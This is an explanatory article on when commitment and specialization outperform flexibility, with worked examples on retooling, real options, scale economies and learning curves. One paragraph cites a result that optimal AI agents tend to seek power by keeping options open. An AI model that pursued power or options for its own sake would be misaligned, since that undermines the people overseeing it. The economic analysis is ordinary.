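# When commitment and specialization outperform flexibility under change

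## What it means to commit or to stay flexible

Manufacturers buy machines before they know which products will sell, and students train for an occupation years before they enter it. Both commit resources now for a payoff that comes later, when conditions may have changed. The usual advice is to hedge and keep options open, but economists, operations researchers and organizational researchers have also worked out when commitment does better. Commitment here means putting nearly everything into one path, fitting skills and equipment to it, and accepting the expense and effort of switching if the path turns out to be wrong. Few of these researchers think either policy is always better, but they disagree about which conditions favor commitment and how often real factories, markets and careers meet them.

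### The basic terms

Commitment means putting resources into one path in a way that is costly to undo. A chemical company that builds a plant for a single compound is far more committed than a company that rents warehouse space by the month. In the outline of his book *Commitment* printed by the bookseller Booktopia, the strategy scholar Pankaj Ghemawat defines commitment as "the tendency of strategies to persist over time" and gives four causes: lock-in, lock-out, lags and inertia. His definition is broader because it includes inertia, and an organization can keep an old strategy out of habit without having sunk money into it. The narrower definition is more useful to someone still deciding whether to sink the money.

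A switching cost is whatever it takes to move from one path to another, including the output lost during the move. *The Costs of Substitution* (von Weizsacker, 1984) treats the decision to switch from one good to its substitute as an investment decision when switching carries a one-time cost. Switching makes sense only if the buyer stays with the new good long enough to recover that cost.

Commitment is a matter of degree, but a firm that could recover most of the money it invests may still have to decide almost as if it could recover none. *Optimal Investment with Costly Reversibility* (1996) is a theoretical analysis of firms that buy and resell capital. It shows that even a small gap between the purchase price and the resale price puts the cost of using capital closer to its level when investment is completely irreversible than to its level when firms can resell at the purchase price.

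Specialization means fitting skills, equipment or organization to a narrow range of tasks. Flexibility is the ability to change course later at low cost. The economist Verena Hagspiel compares the two in a model of a monopolist that sells two products under uncertain demand. Dedicated capacity makes only one product, while flexible capacity costs more to buy but lets the firm switch between products at no cost. "Flexibility" has several other senses, which Evans (1991) relates by family resemblance in *Strategic Flexibility for High Technology Manoeuvres*. Jones and Ostroy (1984), in *Flexibility and Uncertainty*, defined it formally for sequential decisions and tied its value to how much information the decision-maker expects to receive.

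Someone can be specialized without being committed, or committed without being specialized. Ghemawat and Delsol (1998), in *Commitment versus Flexibility*, distinguish resources that are specific to a use from resources that are specific to a firm, and point out that neither kind of specificity always implies the other. A pilot trained on one type of airliner is narrowly specialized, but any carrier that flies that type can hire her. An office manager who can do any job in the office is a generalist, but he can't easily move to another company if his value lies in knowing his current one's people and unwritten procedures.

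The same holds for a company's equipment and staff. Sohl and Folta (2021), in *Declining Markets, Resource Specificity, and Redeployment Decisions*, consider a headquarters deciding whether to pull a resource out of a shrinking market. In their framework, usage specificity affects the cost of adjusting the resource to another business, and firm specificity affects whether the company moves it internally at all. Sometimes the obstacle has little to do with the resource. *Resource redeployment* (2026) points to an organization's "pipes" (its business units, and which managers hold decision rights over them) and "prisms" (the metrics by which managers judge performance). A machine that would earn more in another division may stay where it is because nobody has the authority to move it, or because no metric captures the gain. A 1982 thesis, *Flexibility in policy formation*, likewise lists mobility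 of resources and versatility of personnel as separate capabilities.

Hedging means spreading resources over several paths so that no single failure is ruinous. Unlike flexibility, it doesn't require the ability to change anything, but the two are often confused. The strategy writer Igor Ansoff, for example, described flexibility in 1965 with the proverb about eggs and baskets. Biologists distinguish the two ideas more carefully. *Genomic signatures of local adaptation to the degree of environmental predictability*, a study of rotifers (microscopic aquatic animals), separates plasticity from bet hedging. In plasticity, an individual modifies its form to suit the conditions, whereas in bet hedging a single genotype produces several forms, so that some are likely to suit whatever conditions arrive. Plasticity is the counterpart of flexibility, and it depends on the organism being able to respond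 in time.

### A production line that needs retooling

Suppose that a manufacturer can buy one of two production lines. The specialized line earns 4 a year and the flexible line earns 2. Each year, with probability *p*, demand moves to another product. The owner of the specialized line must then retool it at cost *R*, after which it earns its 4 as before; the flexible line adapts free of charge. Over many years the averages are:

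- specialized line: 4 − *pR* a year
- flexible line: 2 a year

The specialized line earns more on average while *pR* is below 2. With *R* = 5, the break-even is *p* = 0.4, a change in 40% of years. The specialized line loses money in every year of change (4 − 5 = −1), but at *p* = 0.4 changes come on average 2.5 years apart. In that time it earns 5 more than the flexible line before retooling, which is just enough to pay for the retooling.

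The table gives the specialized line's average yearly earnings, to compare with the flexible line's constant 2.

| Retooling cost *R* | Change in 10% of years | 20% | 40% | 60% | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 100% |
| 5 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 40% |
| 10 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 | 20% |

Commitment wins as long as the frequency of change (*p*) times the cost of being caught out (*R*) is smaller than the gain from commitment (here 4 − 2 = 2 a year). In the top row, the specialized line never falls behind even if demand shifts every year, so rapid change alone is not an argument for flexibility. The gain also depends on how close a specialized plant runs to its best scale of production. In 1939, George Stigler described the choice as one between two cost curves. One plant reaches a very low unit cost at its best scale but becomes expensive away from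 it, while the other has a higher minimum cost and a flatter curve around it.

One assumption in the arithmetic is that the owner always retools. If a line with the wrong tools earns nothing, waiting a year forfeits 4 and saves 5*p* on average, since it avoids a wasted retooling only if demand moves again. Retooling at once is therefore right for any *p* below 80%, provided the line has many years left. In the line's last year, retooling is wrong because the owner would pay 5 to earn 4. *The value of flexibility*, an MIT Energy Lab working paper on projects that can switch between modes of operation, shows the same pattern. Early in a project's life, the best rule is to switch as soon as the gain in value exceeds the switching cost, but towards the end the gain must be significantly larger than that.

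Another assumption is that only the average counts. At *p* = 0.3 the specialized line averages 2.5 and beats the flexible one, but demand has a 2.7% chance of moving three years in a row, in which case the specialized line loses 3 while the flexible line would have earned 6. A firm with thin reserves may not survive long enough to earn the average. This is presumably part of why the evidence on survival differs from the evidence on profitability. *Flexibility, Profitability and Survival* reports that a positive link between flexibility and survival is well supported empirically, but that the link with profitability is complex.

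The manufacturer could also hedge by buying two half-size specialized lines, one for product A and one for product B, each earning 2 when customers want its product. As long as demand only moves between A and B, the pair earns a steady 2 without retooling, the same as the flexible line. If demand moves to product C, both specialized lines earn nothing until the manufacturer retools, while the flexible line keeps earning 2 if C is within its range. The hedge protects against the changes the manufacturer thought of when buying.

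### Four features of change

The probability *p* measures only how often change happens. Changes also differ in size, in predictability, and in whether they have a direction. Most combinations occur in nature, and *The contribution of evolvability to the eco‐evolutionary dynamics of competing species* lists several: daily weather in a tropical rainforest is random, the seasons are predictable, and ice ages push conditions in one direction for long periods.

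Business research has often reduced all of this to one label. In *A Multidimensional Conceptualization of Environmental Velocity*, McCarthy, Lawrence and colleagues (2010) reviewed studies that sort industries into "high", "moderate" and "low" velocity, and found the sorting inconsistent. Some researchers had classed health care as high velocity and others as moderate. One study classed biotechnology as high velocity even though its products take ten to twenty years to develop and stay on the market about as long. McCarthy and colleagues propose recording at least the rate of change and its direction, meaning how continuous it is, separately for demand, competitors, technology and regulation. Computers that get faster every year continue an existing path, whereas the move from film to digital photography broke one. Following Wholey and Brittain, they count change as more discontinuous when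 shifts in its path are more frequent, larger and harder to predict.

In the retooling example each feature enters at a different place:

- Frequency is *p* itself.
- Size mostly affects *R*. A new shade of paint costs little to accommodate and a new kind of engine may require a new line. A large enough change also takes demand outside the range of the flexible line, whose owner then faces a bill as well, after years of earning 2 where 4 was available.
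- Direction affects how much of the old investment survives. If each year's product is a slightly lighter version of the last, the owner can design tools with the next version in mind. A reversal of the trend would catch out that same owner badly.
- Foresight affects *R* again, through timing. If a year's warning lets the owner retool during a planned shutdown for 3 instead of 5, the break-even rises from 40% of years to 67%.

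Frequent change that people can foresee, such as seasonal shifts in demand, may harm a specialist less than rare change that nobody expects.

Some modelling evidence indicates that these features act separately. *Optimal Structure, Market Dynamism, and the Strategy of Simple Rules* (Davis, Eisenhardt and Bingham, 2009) simulates an organization facing a stream of business opportunities, each a string of ten features with the value 0 or 1. The organization's rules fix some of its ten actions in advance, and it improvises the rest at random. It collects the payoff if enough actions match the opportunity. Improvising uses more of a limited stock of attention than following a rule does, so rules save attention but narrow the range of opportunities the organization can catch. Davis and colleagues call the number of fixed actions the amount of structure. They ran the model for 200 time steps at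 low and high values of four properties of the environment: velocity (how fast opportunities arrive), complexity (how many features the organization must get right), ambiguity (how many it misperceives) and unpredictability (how little pattern the opportunities share).

Only unpredictability changed the best amount of structure. The less pattern there was, the fewer actions it was best to fix in advance. More than doubling the velocity raised performance at every level of structure but did not change which level was best. Performance fell more gradually with too much structure than with too little.

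The simulation supports the narrow point that speed and unpredictability are different things, and that an organization can fit itself closely to a fast environment if the environment has a pattern to fit. It does not show that frequency is unimportant. Velocity in the model is the rate at which new opportunities arrive, so higher velocity only helps. Old investments, which here are the rules, never become obsolete during a run and nobody pays to replace them, so the model has nothing that corresponds to *R*.

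A simulation from evolutionary biology, *Evolution of anticipatory effects mediated by epigenetic changes*, included the costs of flexibility and produced a comparable result. Some form of plasticity consistently evolved where the environment changed fast enough and its predictability was at least 0.3 on the model's scale. Plasticity that an individual could reverse within its lifetime required even faster change. Predictability can therefore also favour flexibility, because an organism that bears the costs of being adjustable needs some cue about which way to adjust. Whether foresight favours commitment or flexibility depends on what it allows each to do, which cannot be determined from a single measure of turbulence (how often, and how unpredictably, payoffs change).

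### The positions in the dispute

Whether commitment outperforms flexibility also matters for predictions about artificial agents. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions (rules that score outcomes and so represent an agent's goal) make it optimal to keep a range of options available. But if commitment often works better than flexibility in the settings where such agents work, a capable agent may have good reason to give options up.

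The argument for flexibility is that it lets an organization act on information that arrives after its first decision. IESE Business School, summarizing Ghemawat's work for managers of digital platforms, describes the practical approach as pacing commitment until more is known. There are three separate arguments for commitment. First, costs fall with volume and practice. Second, according to research on organizational learning, frequent change can be a reason for an organization to use what it already knows, because whatever it discovers by searching soon goes out of date. Third, competitors may behave differently towards a firm that cannot easily retreat. *The Value of Resource Redeployability in the Face of Commited Rivals* describes the resulting tension between the advantages of being able to move resources and the disadvantages of competitors knowing that a firm can do so.

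## The case for flexibility: information arrives later

A manufacturer chooses a plant once but decides how much to make each week, so he makes the weekly decisions with better information than he had when he chose the plant. Economists therefore argue that it can be profitable to buy a plant that looks worse on today's forecasts if that plant lets him do more with what he learns later.

### Plants built for many levels of output

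Stigler's 1939 article dealt with costs in the short run, when a firm already has its plant and can vary only its output. Stigler first assumed that technology dictates one best plant, then dropped that assumption as unrealistic. Owners whose sales fluctuate a lot build adaptability into their plants, at a cost. The specialized plant is built for *X* units, while the one with the flatter cost curve is designed to be "passably efficient from X/2 to 2X units per week" (quoted in Fleischman, *The Endogeneity of Employment Adjustment Costs*, 1996). According to the blog post *The Mirage of Economic Efficiency* (2008), nuclear power stations are a common illustration of this trade-off, on the assumption (which its author doubts) that they produce electricity more cheaply than other stations.

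The following numbers are invented for illustration. Two plants are both designed for 10 units a week, and producing *q* units costs

*cq* + (*q* − 10)²/(2*k*).

Here *c* is the basic cost per unit, and the second term is the penalty for producing more or fewer than 10 units. A larger *k* makes the penalty smaller. The specialized plant has *c* = 8 and *k* = 1, and the flexible plant has *c* = 8.5 and *k* = 4.

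| Cost per unit at an output of | 5 | 8 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialized plant | 10.50 | 8.25 | 8.00 | 8.83 | 10.50 |
| Flexible plant | 9.13 | 8.56 | 8.50 | 8.71 | 9.13 |

The specialized plant is cheaper between about 7 and 14 units, but clearly worse at half or double the design output (Stigler's *X*/2 and 2*X*).

Stigler compared the costs of producing at different levels of output, and Fleischman adds the cost of moving from one level to another. That cost can be high even in a plant with a flat cost curve. In a clothing factory, each worker runs one sewing machine, so the owner can add or drop workers without changing anyone else's job. On a car assembly line, the workers depend on each other, and removing some means redesigning the jobs of the rest, so carmakers tend to vary working hours instead.

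### Deferring the decision

Around 1940 the economist Albert Hart argued more generally that a firm that expects its forecasts to improve can leave some decisions until they have. He regarded such postponement as a main way of coping with uncertainty. He objected to merging all the forecasts a firm might hold next year into a single forecast today, because a firm that does so plans as though it will learn nothing in the meantime.

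Suppose a plant costs 100 to build and has no resale value. In a year, the firm will learn whether the plant's later earnings are worth 150 or 70, which are equally likely. Building now gains 10 on average (110 − 100), plus the first year's earnings. Waiting, and building only after good news, gains 25 on average (half of 50). Ignoring interest, the firm should wait unless the first year's earnings exceed 15. Waiting avoids an average loss of 15, because half the time the plant's later earnings would be worth 30 less than it cost to build. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) treats a fuller version of the problem, in which both the benefits and the cost of an irreversible project change over time and the firm chooses when to invest.

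Waiting does not always keep the most options open, though. *Entry in the Presence of Dueling Options* compares the option to defer with the option to grow, which a firm gets only by entering the market. *Flexibility, Profitability and Survival* gives one reason why entering can open up more options than waiting. Know-how that a firm acquires for one product may later prove useful for others that nobody could have foreseen, and a firm that waits keeps its cash but doesn't gain that know-how. *Entry in the Presence of Dueling Options* cites a fairly large body of empirical work that fits the prediction that managers delay investment when uncertainty is higher, but this work doesn't show whether they are right to delay.

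### Ranking positions by what they leave open

Thomas Marschak and Richard Nelson (1962) split the problem into two moves, with news arriving between them. They call a first move flexible if it leaves good second moves for a wide range of possible news. The best first move is often not the first step of the plan that looks best today. For example, a developer thinks there is a 60% chance that the city will need offices and a 40% chance that it will need flats. Foundations designed for offices will be worth 10 if the city needs offices and 2 if it needs flats, while foundations that can carry either will be worth 8 in both cases. A developer who plans for the likelier outcome compares 10 with 8 and picks the office foundations, even though they are worth only 6.8 on average.

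In Jones and Ostroy's definition, one position is more flexible than another if, for any amount the decision-maker might spend on switching, it gives access to every position the other does and more. Cash is the standard example, since someone holding cash can switch to bonds, a house or a factory at little expense, while the owner of a factory can't easily switch to anything else. Jones and Ostroy use this definition to build a simple model of why people hold money.

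The two plants can be ranked the same way. If the owner will spend up to 2 to depart from the design output, the specialized plant can produce 8 to 12 units and the flexible plant 6 to 14. The flexible plant's range is wider for any other budget too. But many pairs of positions can't be ranked. For example, a chemist can move easily into pharmacy and a carpenter into boatbuilding, and neither set of choices contains the other.

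A ranking of this kind also doesn't show how much to pay for flexibility. In *A Measure of Decision Flexibility*, Shachter (2013) proposes a comparison for a decision-maker who has constant risk aversion and values outcomes in money. He also tries to compensate for uncertainty that the decision-maker failed to anticipate or left out of the model, which is arguably the kind that most makes people want flexibility.

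Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, showed that the prospect of learning more can either raise or lower the amount chosen in the first period, so expecting to learn more is not always a reason to commit less at the start. This is partly because a large first-period choice can be flexible or inflexible, depending on what is being chosen. A large stock of cash leaves more options open than a small one, whereas a large specialized plant usually leaves fewer.

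Willingness to take risks is similarly hard to predict. *Investment Flexibility and Acceptance of Risk* compares an investor who sees the first period's results before investing again with one who must make both decisions in advance. When projects can't be divided, the investor who can adjust sometimes takes less risk, though one might expect the opposite. This holds for all but a handful of the ways people might value wealth.

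### Why variable prices favor the flexible plant

Now let the price *P* at which the two plants sell vary around a mean of 10, with standard deviation σ. The owner sees the price first and then chooses output. Another unit is worth making as long as it costs less than the price, which gives an output of 10 + *k*(*P* − *c*). The profit at that output is 10(*P* − *c*) + *k*(*P* − *c*)²/2. Averaged over all the prices that may occur, this comes to

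10(10 − *c*) + *k*[(10 − *c*)² + σ²]/2.

- specialized plant: 22 + σ²/2
- flexible plant: 19.5 + 2σ²

At a steady price the specialized plant earns 2.5 more. The flexible plant overtakes it once 1.5σ² exceeds 2.5, which happens when the standard deviation is above about 1.29, or 13% of the mean price. (The formula holds as long as the price stays above 6, where the flexible plant's output would reach zero.)

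Variance helps because the owner adjusts output in response. Whenever the price moves away from 10, an owner who follows it earns more than one who always produces the amount that is best at 10. When the price rises, he sells additional units at the higher price, and when it falls, he avoids making units that would cost more than they sell for. His advantage is *k*(*P* − 10)²/2 in both cases. A price movement of 2 in either direction is therefore worth 2 to the owner of the specialized plant and 8 to the owner of the flexible one.

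Suppose, for instance, that the price is 8 half the time and 12 the other half, so that σ = 2.

| | Output at 8 | Profit at 8 | Output at 12 | Profit at 12 | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialized plant | 10 | 0 | 14 | 48 | 24 |
| Flexible plant | 8 | −4.5 | 24 | 59.5 | 27.5 |

People often think of flexibility as a kind of insurance, but here it works the other way. The flexible plant does worse in the bad weeks and earns its whole advantage in the good ones. An owner with little cash in reserve might sensibly prefer the specialized plant even though its average is lower. (The flexible plant does have the smaller loss if the price falls below about 6.8.)

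Even if the price were 12 every week, the flexible plant would earn 59.5 against 48 because it can produce 24 units cheaply, so some of its advantage at that price does not come from variability. The same ambiguity affects a common measure of flexibility, the slope of the marginal cost curve, which is how quickly the cost of one more unit rises with output. In the two plants that slope is 1/*k*. Weiss (2001), in *Flexibility and Competition in U.S. Food Manufacturing Industries*, follows Stigler in using this measure. Firms in his theoretical model choose between a steep curve with no fixed cost and a flatter curve with a fixed cost, and the flatter one becomes more attractive as the market grows. Demand in the model never fluctuates, so the firms have no news to respond to and the result is about market size.

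The example also keeps the mean price at 10 however much the price varies, but in a whole economy, uncertainty may reduce demand. The blog post *Uncertainty Increases Profits?* cites research by Baker, Bloom and Davis in which industrial production falls under policy uncertainty, and gives the usual explanation that worried people save more and buy less. If a standard deviation of 2 came with a fall in the mean price from 10 to 9.5, the flexible plant would earn 20, hardly more than the 19.5 it earns at a steady price of 10. The specialized plant would earn 18.1, down from 22. Uncertainty of this kind is bad for nearly everyone, although it still makes the flexible plant more profitable than the specialized one.

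### Information has to come before the choice

The argument depends on the owner seeing the price before choosing output. If he has to fix output in advance, the specialized plant earns 22 on average and the flexible plant earns 19.5, no matter how much the price varies.

Most owners are somewhere in between and have a forecast. For them, σ² in the formula becomes the part of the price variance that the forecast explains. With σ = 2 the price variance is 4, and the flexible plant is worth choosing only if the forecast explains at least 1.67 of that, or about 42%. Foreseeable swings are therefore a good reason to buy flexibility. Fleischman finds that adjusting employment costs less in US manufacturing industries where employment is more volatile, and reports some evidence that predictable seasonal swings matter more for this than random ones.

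More turbulence can make the specialized plant the better choice, although someone who looked only at price volatility would recommend switching to the flexible one. Suppose that prices have a variance of 4 and forecasts explain half of it. The explained part is 2, and the flexible plant is better. If the variance then doubles to 8 and forecasts explain only a fifth of it, the explained part falls to 1.6, and the specialized plant is better.

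The economists in this tradition mostly assume that information arrives on its own. In many organizations someone has to look for it, which is why the organizational theorist James March warned in 1991 against too much exploitation (refining what already works) at the expense of exploration.

### The owner has to be able to act

At a price of 12 the flexible plant makes 24 units, up from 16 at a price of 10, and needs more materials, workers and trucks to do it. If the owner can get materials for only 16 units, profit at the high price drops from 59.5 to 51.5 and average profit from 27.5 to 23.5. The specialized plant never needs materials for more than 14 units, so its average profit stays at 24, which is now higher than the flexible plant's. This happens even though the price varies as much as before and the owner knows it just as well.

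People who disagree with a decision can also prevent a firm from adapting. *The Economic Value of Flexibility When There Is Disagreement* defines flexibility as the ability to make a decision that others disagree with, and values it as an option. The option is worth less the more closely the decision-maker's future opinion will match the opinions of those who could block the decision. A manager doesn't need much discretion if the board will interpret new information the same way. But if the board will disagree, a manager without discretion may be unable to adapt even a very adaptable plant. Money spent on the plant is then partly wasted, and changing who decides might do more good for less money.

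### Earlier investment can change the payoffs

So far we have assumed that the price varies for outside reasons, regardless of how many firms own flexible plants. This is a fair approximation when one small firm switches to a flexible plant, but not when the whole industry does. Flexible plants produce more when the price is high, which lowers the price, and less when it is low, which raises it.

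Suppose that shifts in demand would give the price a standard deviation of 2.5 if nobody changed output, and that an industry of specialized plants reduces this to 2. Flexible plants respond four times as strongly to the price. If demand follows a straight line, an industry made up of them reduces the standard deviation to 1.25, just under the break-even of 1.29. A firm surrounded by specialized plants should therefore buy a flexible one, and a firm surrounded by flexible plants should buy a specialized one. (The calculation keeps the mean price at 10. Flexible plants produce more on average, so in practice they would also lower the mean, which would hurt them more than it hurts specialized plants.)

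The industry would end up with both flexible and inflexible firms, even if all the firms started out the same. Weiss reaches a similar result in a different way, using a model of two identical competitors in which it can be profitable for one to choose the flexible technology and the other the inflexible one. He also finds that firms in his model are less flexible than would be best for society, because they ignore flexibility's benefits to consumers.

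Investment that firms can't undo also changes the pattern of prices. When demand rises, new firms build plants, and their output limits how far the price can climb. If demand later falls, those plants remain and the price drops. High prices, which gave the flexible plant its advantage in the table above, become rarer. Caballero and Pindyck (1996), in *Uncertainty, Investment, and Industry Evolution*, model a competitive industry in which irreversible investment shapes the distribution of prices and those prices in turn affect which firms enter.

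A firm's own past investment can matter just as much. In the example of the plant that costs 100, the firm that waits a year is assumed to find the same opportunity. But a firm that built at once would have a year's practice running the plant by then. If that practice gave it a lasting cost advantage worth more than 15 on top of its first year's earnings, waiting would be the wrong choice, even though the firm gets the news on time and is free to act on it.

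## The case for commitment: costs fall with volume and practice

A firm that waits for better information produces nothing in the meantime, and a firm that hedges produces a little of several things. Both give up volume, which would lower their costs. Producing more each year lets a firm use cheaper methods, and costs also fall as the firm gains practice. If either effect is strong, committing fully to one path may be worth considerable risk.

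### Economies of scale

The simplest economies of scale come from costs that stay the same however much the firm makes. Suppose that designing a product and its tools costs 1,000, and that materials and labor cost 5 per unit. Each unit then costs 15 in a run of 100 and 6 in a run of 1,000. A firm that hedges by making 500 units each of two designs pays the 1,000 twice, so each unit costs 7.

Adam Smith described another source of lower costs, the division of labor, in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). He reported that ten workers who divided pin-making into separate operations made about 48,000 pins a day, while an untrained person working alone might not make 20. He gave three reasons: each worker got better at one operation, nobody lost time moving between operations, and people invented machines for the narrower tasks. But a workshop that can sell only 500 pins a day can't keep ten specialists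 busy, which is why Smith thought the size of the market limits the division of labor.

For whole plants, engineers use a rule of thumb. Manca (2015), in *Plant Economics*, a set of university lectures, gives it for estimating the cost of equipment from the known cost of a similar unit:

cost of B = cost of A × (capacity of B / capacity of A)^0.6.

Doubling a plant's capacity multiplies its cost by 2^0.6, or about 1.52, so one double-size plant costs 24% less than two single ones. This is partly because a tank with twice the volume and the same shape needs only 59% more wall area.

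The exponent varies by process. Seoul National University's *Estimation of Capital Costs* lists values from 0.45 for chlorine to 0.80 for vinyl acetate, with 0.60 for methanol, nitric acid, PVC and styrene. One double-sized chlorine plant would cost 32% less than two smaller ones, but the saving for vinyl acetate would be only 13%. The trade magazine Chemical Engineering (2024) warns that an arbitrary exponent can badly misstate a project's cost, so the 24% saving is only a default.

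The saving also depends on filling the plant. At an exponent of 0.6, a double-size plant has lower capital costs per unit than a fully used plant half its size only if it runs above 76% of capacity. For vinyl acetate, the threshold is 87%. Economies of scale therefore favor commitment when the owner can count on the volume, but they increase the loss when demand falls short. They also make hedging more expensive. Under the 0.6 rule, two half-size lines, like those in the retooling example, would cost 32% more to build than one full-size line.

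### Wright's law

Scale depends on how much a producer makes now, whereas learning-by-doing depends on how much it has made in total. If one shipyard builds 10 ships a year for ten years and another builds 100 in a single year, both end up with the experience of 100 ships, but only the second has the advantages of scale. If the second yard's orders then fall to 10 a year, it loses those advantages at once, though not necessarily its experience. A firm with enough money can buy scale immediately by building a large plant, but to get experience from its own production, it has to make the expensive early units first.

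The aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed the standard formula in 1936. As Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer describe it, he conjectured that the cost of making a given model of airplane in a given plant falls as a power function of the number already made. If *z* is cumulative production and *c* is unit cost, then

*c* is proportional to *z*^(−α).

Each doubling of *z* multiplies the cost by 2^(−α), so the cost falls by 1 − 2^(−α), which is called the learning rate. With α = 0.32 the learning rate is 20%, so a unit cost of 100 falls to 80 after one doubling, 64 after two and 51 after three. Each doubling takes more units than the last. A firm needs 10 more units to double its experience after making 10, and 1,000 more after making 1,000.

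*Wright meets Markowitz* (Way, Lafond and colleagues, 2018) cites a survey by Dutton and Thomas in which the vast majority of measured learning rates lie between 5% and 40%. Minerals and fossil fuels mostly have rates near zero.

Wright's law supports commitment only if production causes the fall in cost. Lafond and colleagues note that people have often assumed this and used it to justify public support for whole industries. But the same pattern can arise without any learning from production. Suppose an industry's cumulative production doubles every four years while outside inventions lower its costs by 5.4% a year. The cost then falls by 20% per doubling, as in the example above, but a firm that produced nothing would benefit just as much, so it would do better to wait.

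### All in or half and half

Way and colleagues combine Wright's law with the portfolio theory that Harry Markowitz developed for financial investments in 1952. In their model, producing with a technology makes it cheaper, whereas buying a share doesn't normally make the company more efficient. They had clean energy in mind, where a government might back solar panels, offshore wind, nuclear power or a little of each. The model is much simpler than any real energy system.

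A decision-maker has to produce a fixed amount *K* using some combination of technologies A and B, which are perfect substitutes. Each technology starts with a unit cost *c*₀ and past production *z*₀. If the decision-maker makes *q* units with it, its unit cost becomes

*c*₁ = *c*₀ [*z*₀/(*z*₀ + *q*)]^α × e^η.

The bracketed term is Wright's law, and η is a random shock with mean zero and standard deviation σ. When σ = 1, an unfavorable shock of one standard deviation multiplies the cost by about 2.7. The shocks to A and B are independent.

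The total cost *V* is the unit cost of each technology times the number of units made with it, added together. The decision-maker minimizes

expected *V* + λ × variance of *V*,

where λ measures risk aversion. With λ = 0.1, for example, it is worth paying 0.1 more on average to reduce the variance by 1.

Take two identical technologies with *c*₀ = 2, *z*₀ = 1, α = 0.5 and σ = 1, and let *K* = 2. Without noise, making both units with A lowers the unit cost to 2/√3 = 1.15, for a total of 2.31. With an even split, each technology makes one unit at a cost of 2/√2 = 1.41, for a total of 2.83. Using only A saves 18%.

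The table adds the noise, and compares this case with one in which nobody learns (α = 0).

| Share of output in A | 100% | 90% | 75% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost before noise, α = 0.5 | 2.31 | 2.52 | 2.71 | 2.83 |
| Expected cost, α = 0.5 | 3.81 | 4.15 | 4.47 | 4.66 |
| Variance, α = 0.5 | 24.9 | 22.2 | 19.9 | 18.7 |
| Expected cost, α = 0 | 6.59 | 6.59 | 6.59 | 6.59 |
| Variance, α = 0 | 74.7 | 61.3 | 46.7 | 37.4 |

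Without learning, the even split halves the variance at no extra cost, so it beats committing to one technology at any positive λ. With learning, the split raises the expected cost by 0.86 and reduces the variance by only a quarter. The variance falls less because splitting leaves both technologies with higher unit costs, and the shocks are proportional to those costs. Committing to one technology then beats the even split when λ is below about 0.137.

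This comparison covers only two portfolios, so it doesn't identify the best possible mix. On the same objective, putting everything into one technology is optimal only up to a λ of about 0.122. Above that, it is better to put a little into the other technology, and from about 0.16 an even split is best. At 0.137, where the two portfolios tie, a mix of roughly 87% and 13% is slightly better than either.

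The threshold depends heavily on σ. If σ is 0.1 instead of 1, going all in beats the even split until λ reaches about 39. Hedging between these technologies makes sense only if the decision-maker faces large shocks or is extremely averse to small ones.

Way and colleagues' model overstates the advantage of commitment because it applies the final, fully learned cost to every unit made during the period. If each unit instead cost what Wright's law gives when it was made, then before noise, full commitment would cost 2.93 and the even split 3.31. The saving would fall from 18% to 12%.

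### Why the best portfolio jumps

When learning is strong, the best response to a small change may be to abandon one technology almost entirely for another. In ordinary portfolio theory, by contrast, a small change in the outlook for a share justifies only a small change in how much of it to hold.

The reason is that small hedges are expensive. In the example above, someone who has put everything into A and moves a little production to B pays 2 for each new unit, because nobody has practiced making them. Each unit no longer made with A saves only 0.77, which is less than A's unit cost of 1.15 because producing less with A makes its remaining units more expensive. At low risk aversion, total cost rises as production moves away from A and falls only as experience with B accumulates. All-A and all-B are then both local optima, so any small step away from either makes things worse.

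Way and colleagues make the technologies slightly different to see which of the two optima is better. A keeps α = 0.5 and σ = 1, while B is a little noisier, with σ = 1.1, and its α varies. A decision-maker who ignores risk switches from all A to all B when B's α passes 0.596. B has to learn faster than A to match it because large upward shocks raise B's average cost. With risk aversion of λ = 0.1, the switch comes when B's α reaches 0.681. At λ = 0.25, it comes at about 0.71, where the best portfolio changes from roughly 80% A to roughly 80% B.

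If the decision-maker knew only that B's α was 0.70 plus or minus 0.02 (a learning rate between about 37.6% and 39.3%), either portfolio could be the best one. Way and colleagues warn that a measurement error could lead to a portfolio very far from the best one. Its composition could be very different, but its value would differ much less, because the two optima are by definition almost equally good near the switching point. At low risk aversion, responding to the uncertainty by choosing a portfolio midway between the two would be a larger mistake.

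Hedging is even less useful when the shocks are positively correlated, because what hurts A then tends to hurt B too. Negative correlation makes hedging more useful, and in one of the model's examples a correlation of −0.1 is enough to reduce two local optima to a single, diversified one. A decision-maker therefore needs to know how large a harmful change might be and whether it would also hurt the second path.

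### The size of the market and the value of the future

The choice also depends on the amount of future production. With B's α at 0.65 and λ at 0.25, the best portfolio is mostly A, the slower but steadier technology, until *K* reaches about 4, or four times each technology's past production. The best portfolio then jumps to mostly B, because there is enough future production for B to benefit from its faster learning. When *K* is above about 10, nearly everything should go into B at any level of risk aversion.

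A new technology needs a larger market if it has to displace an established one. In an example from Way and colleagues, the incumbent has a unit cost of 1, past production of 100 and α = 0.15. The challenger has a unit cost of 2, past production of 1 and α = 0.2, and both have σ = 0.1. Even a very risk-averse decision-maker should stay entirely with the incumbent unless demand is at least 20 times the challenger's past production. For someone who ignores risk, the break-even under the model's formula is about 40 times. At that point the challenger's cost has fallen by more than half and the incumbent's by 5%.

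Risk aversion therefore helps the challenger here. A cautious decision-maker wants some of the challenger as a hedge before it is worth backing outright, so hedging can be part of leaving an old commitment.

The challenger also needs a patient backer. In a two-period version of the model with demand of 30 in each period, the challenger costs about 1.35 more than the incumbent over the first period (before noise) and 1.59 less over the second. Backing it pays only if 1 saved in the second period is worth at least 0.85 in the first. Way and colleagues similarly find that, at low risk aversion, the best plan switches from all challenger in both periods at a discount rate of 0.1 per period to all incumbent at a rate of 1.0. They suggest treating a period as 30 to 40 years, so a rate of 1.0 is only about 3% a year.

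When the decision-maker is moderately risk-averse and discounts the future only a little, the best plan is to start with the challenger alone and diversify in the second period. Diversifying later is cheaper because the decision-maker has already lowered the challenger's cost.

When learning is negligible, the model reduces to ordinary portfolio theory and the two competing optima disappear. Learning is negligible if α is close to zero or if future production is tiny compared with a technology's past production. The argument from learning is therefore weakest for old products with stable methods, which have little to gain from further practice even if their learning rate is high.

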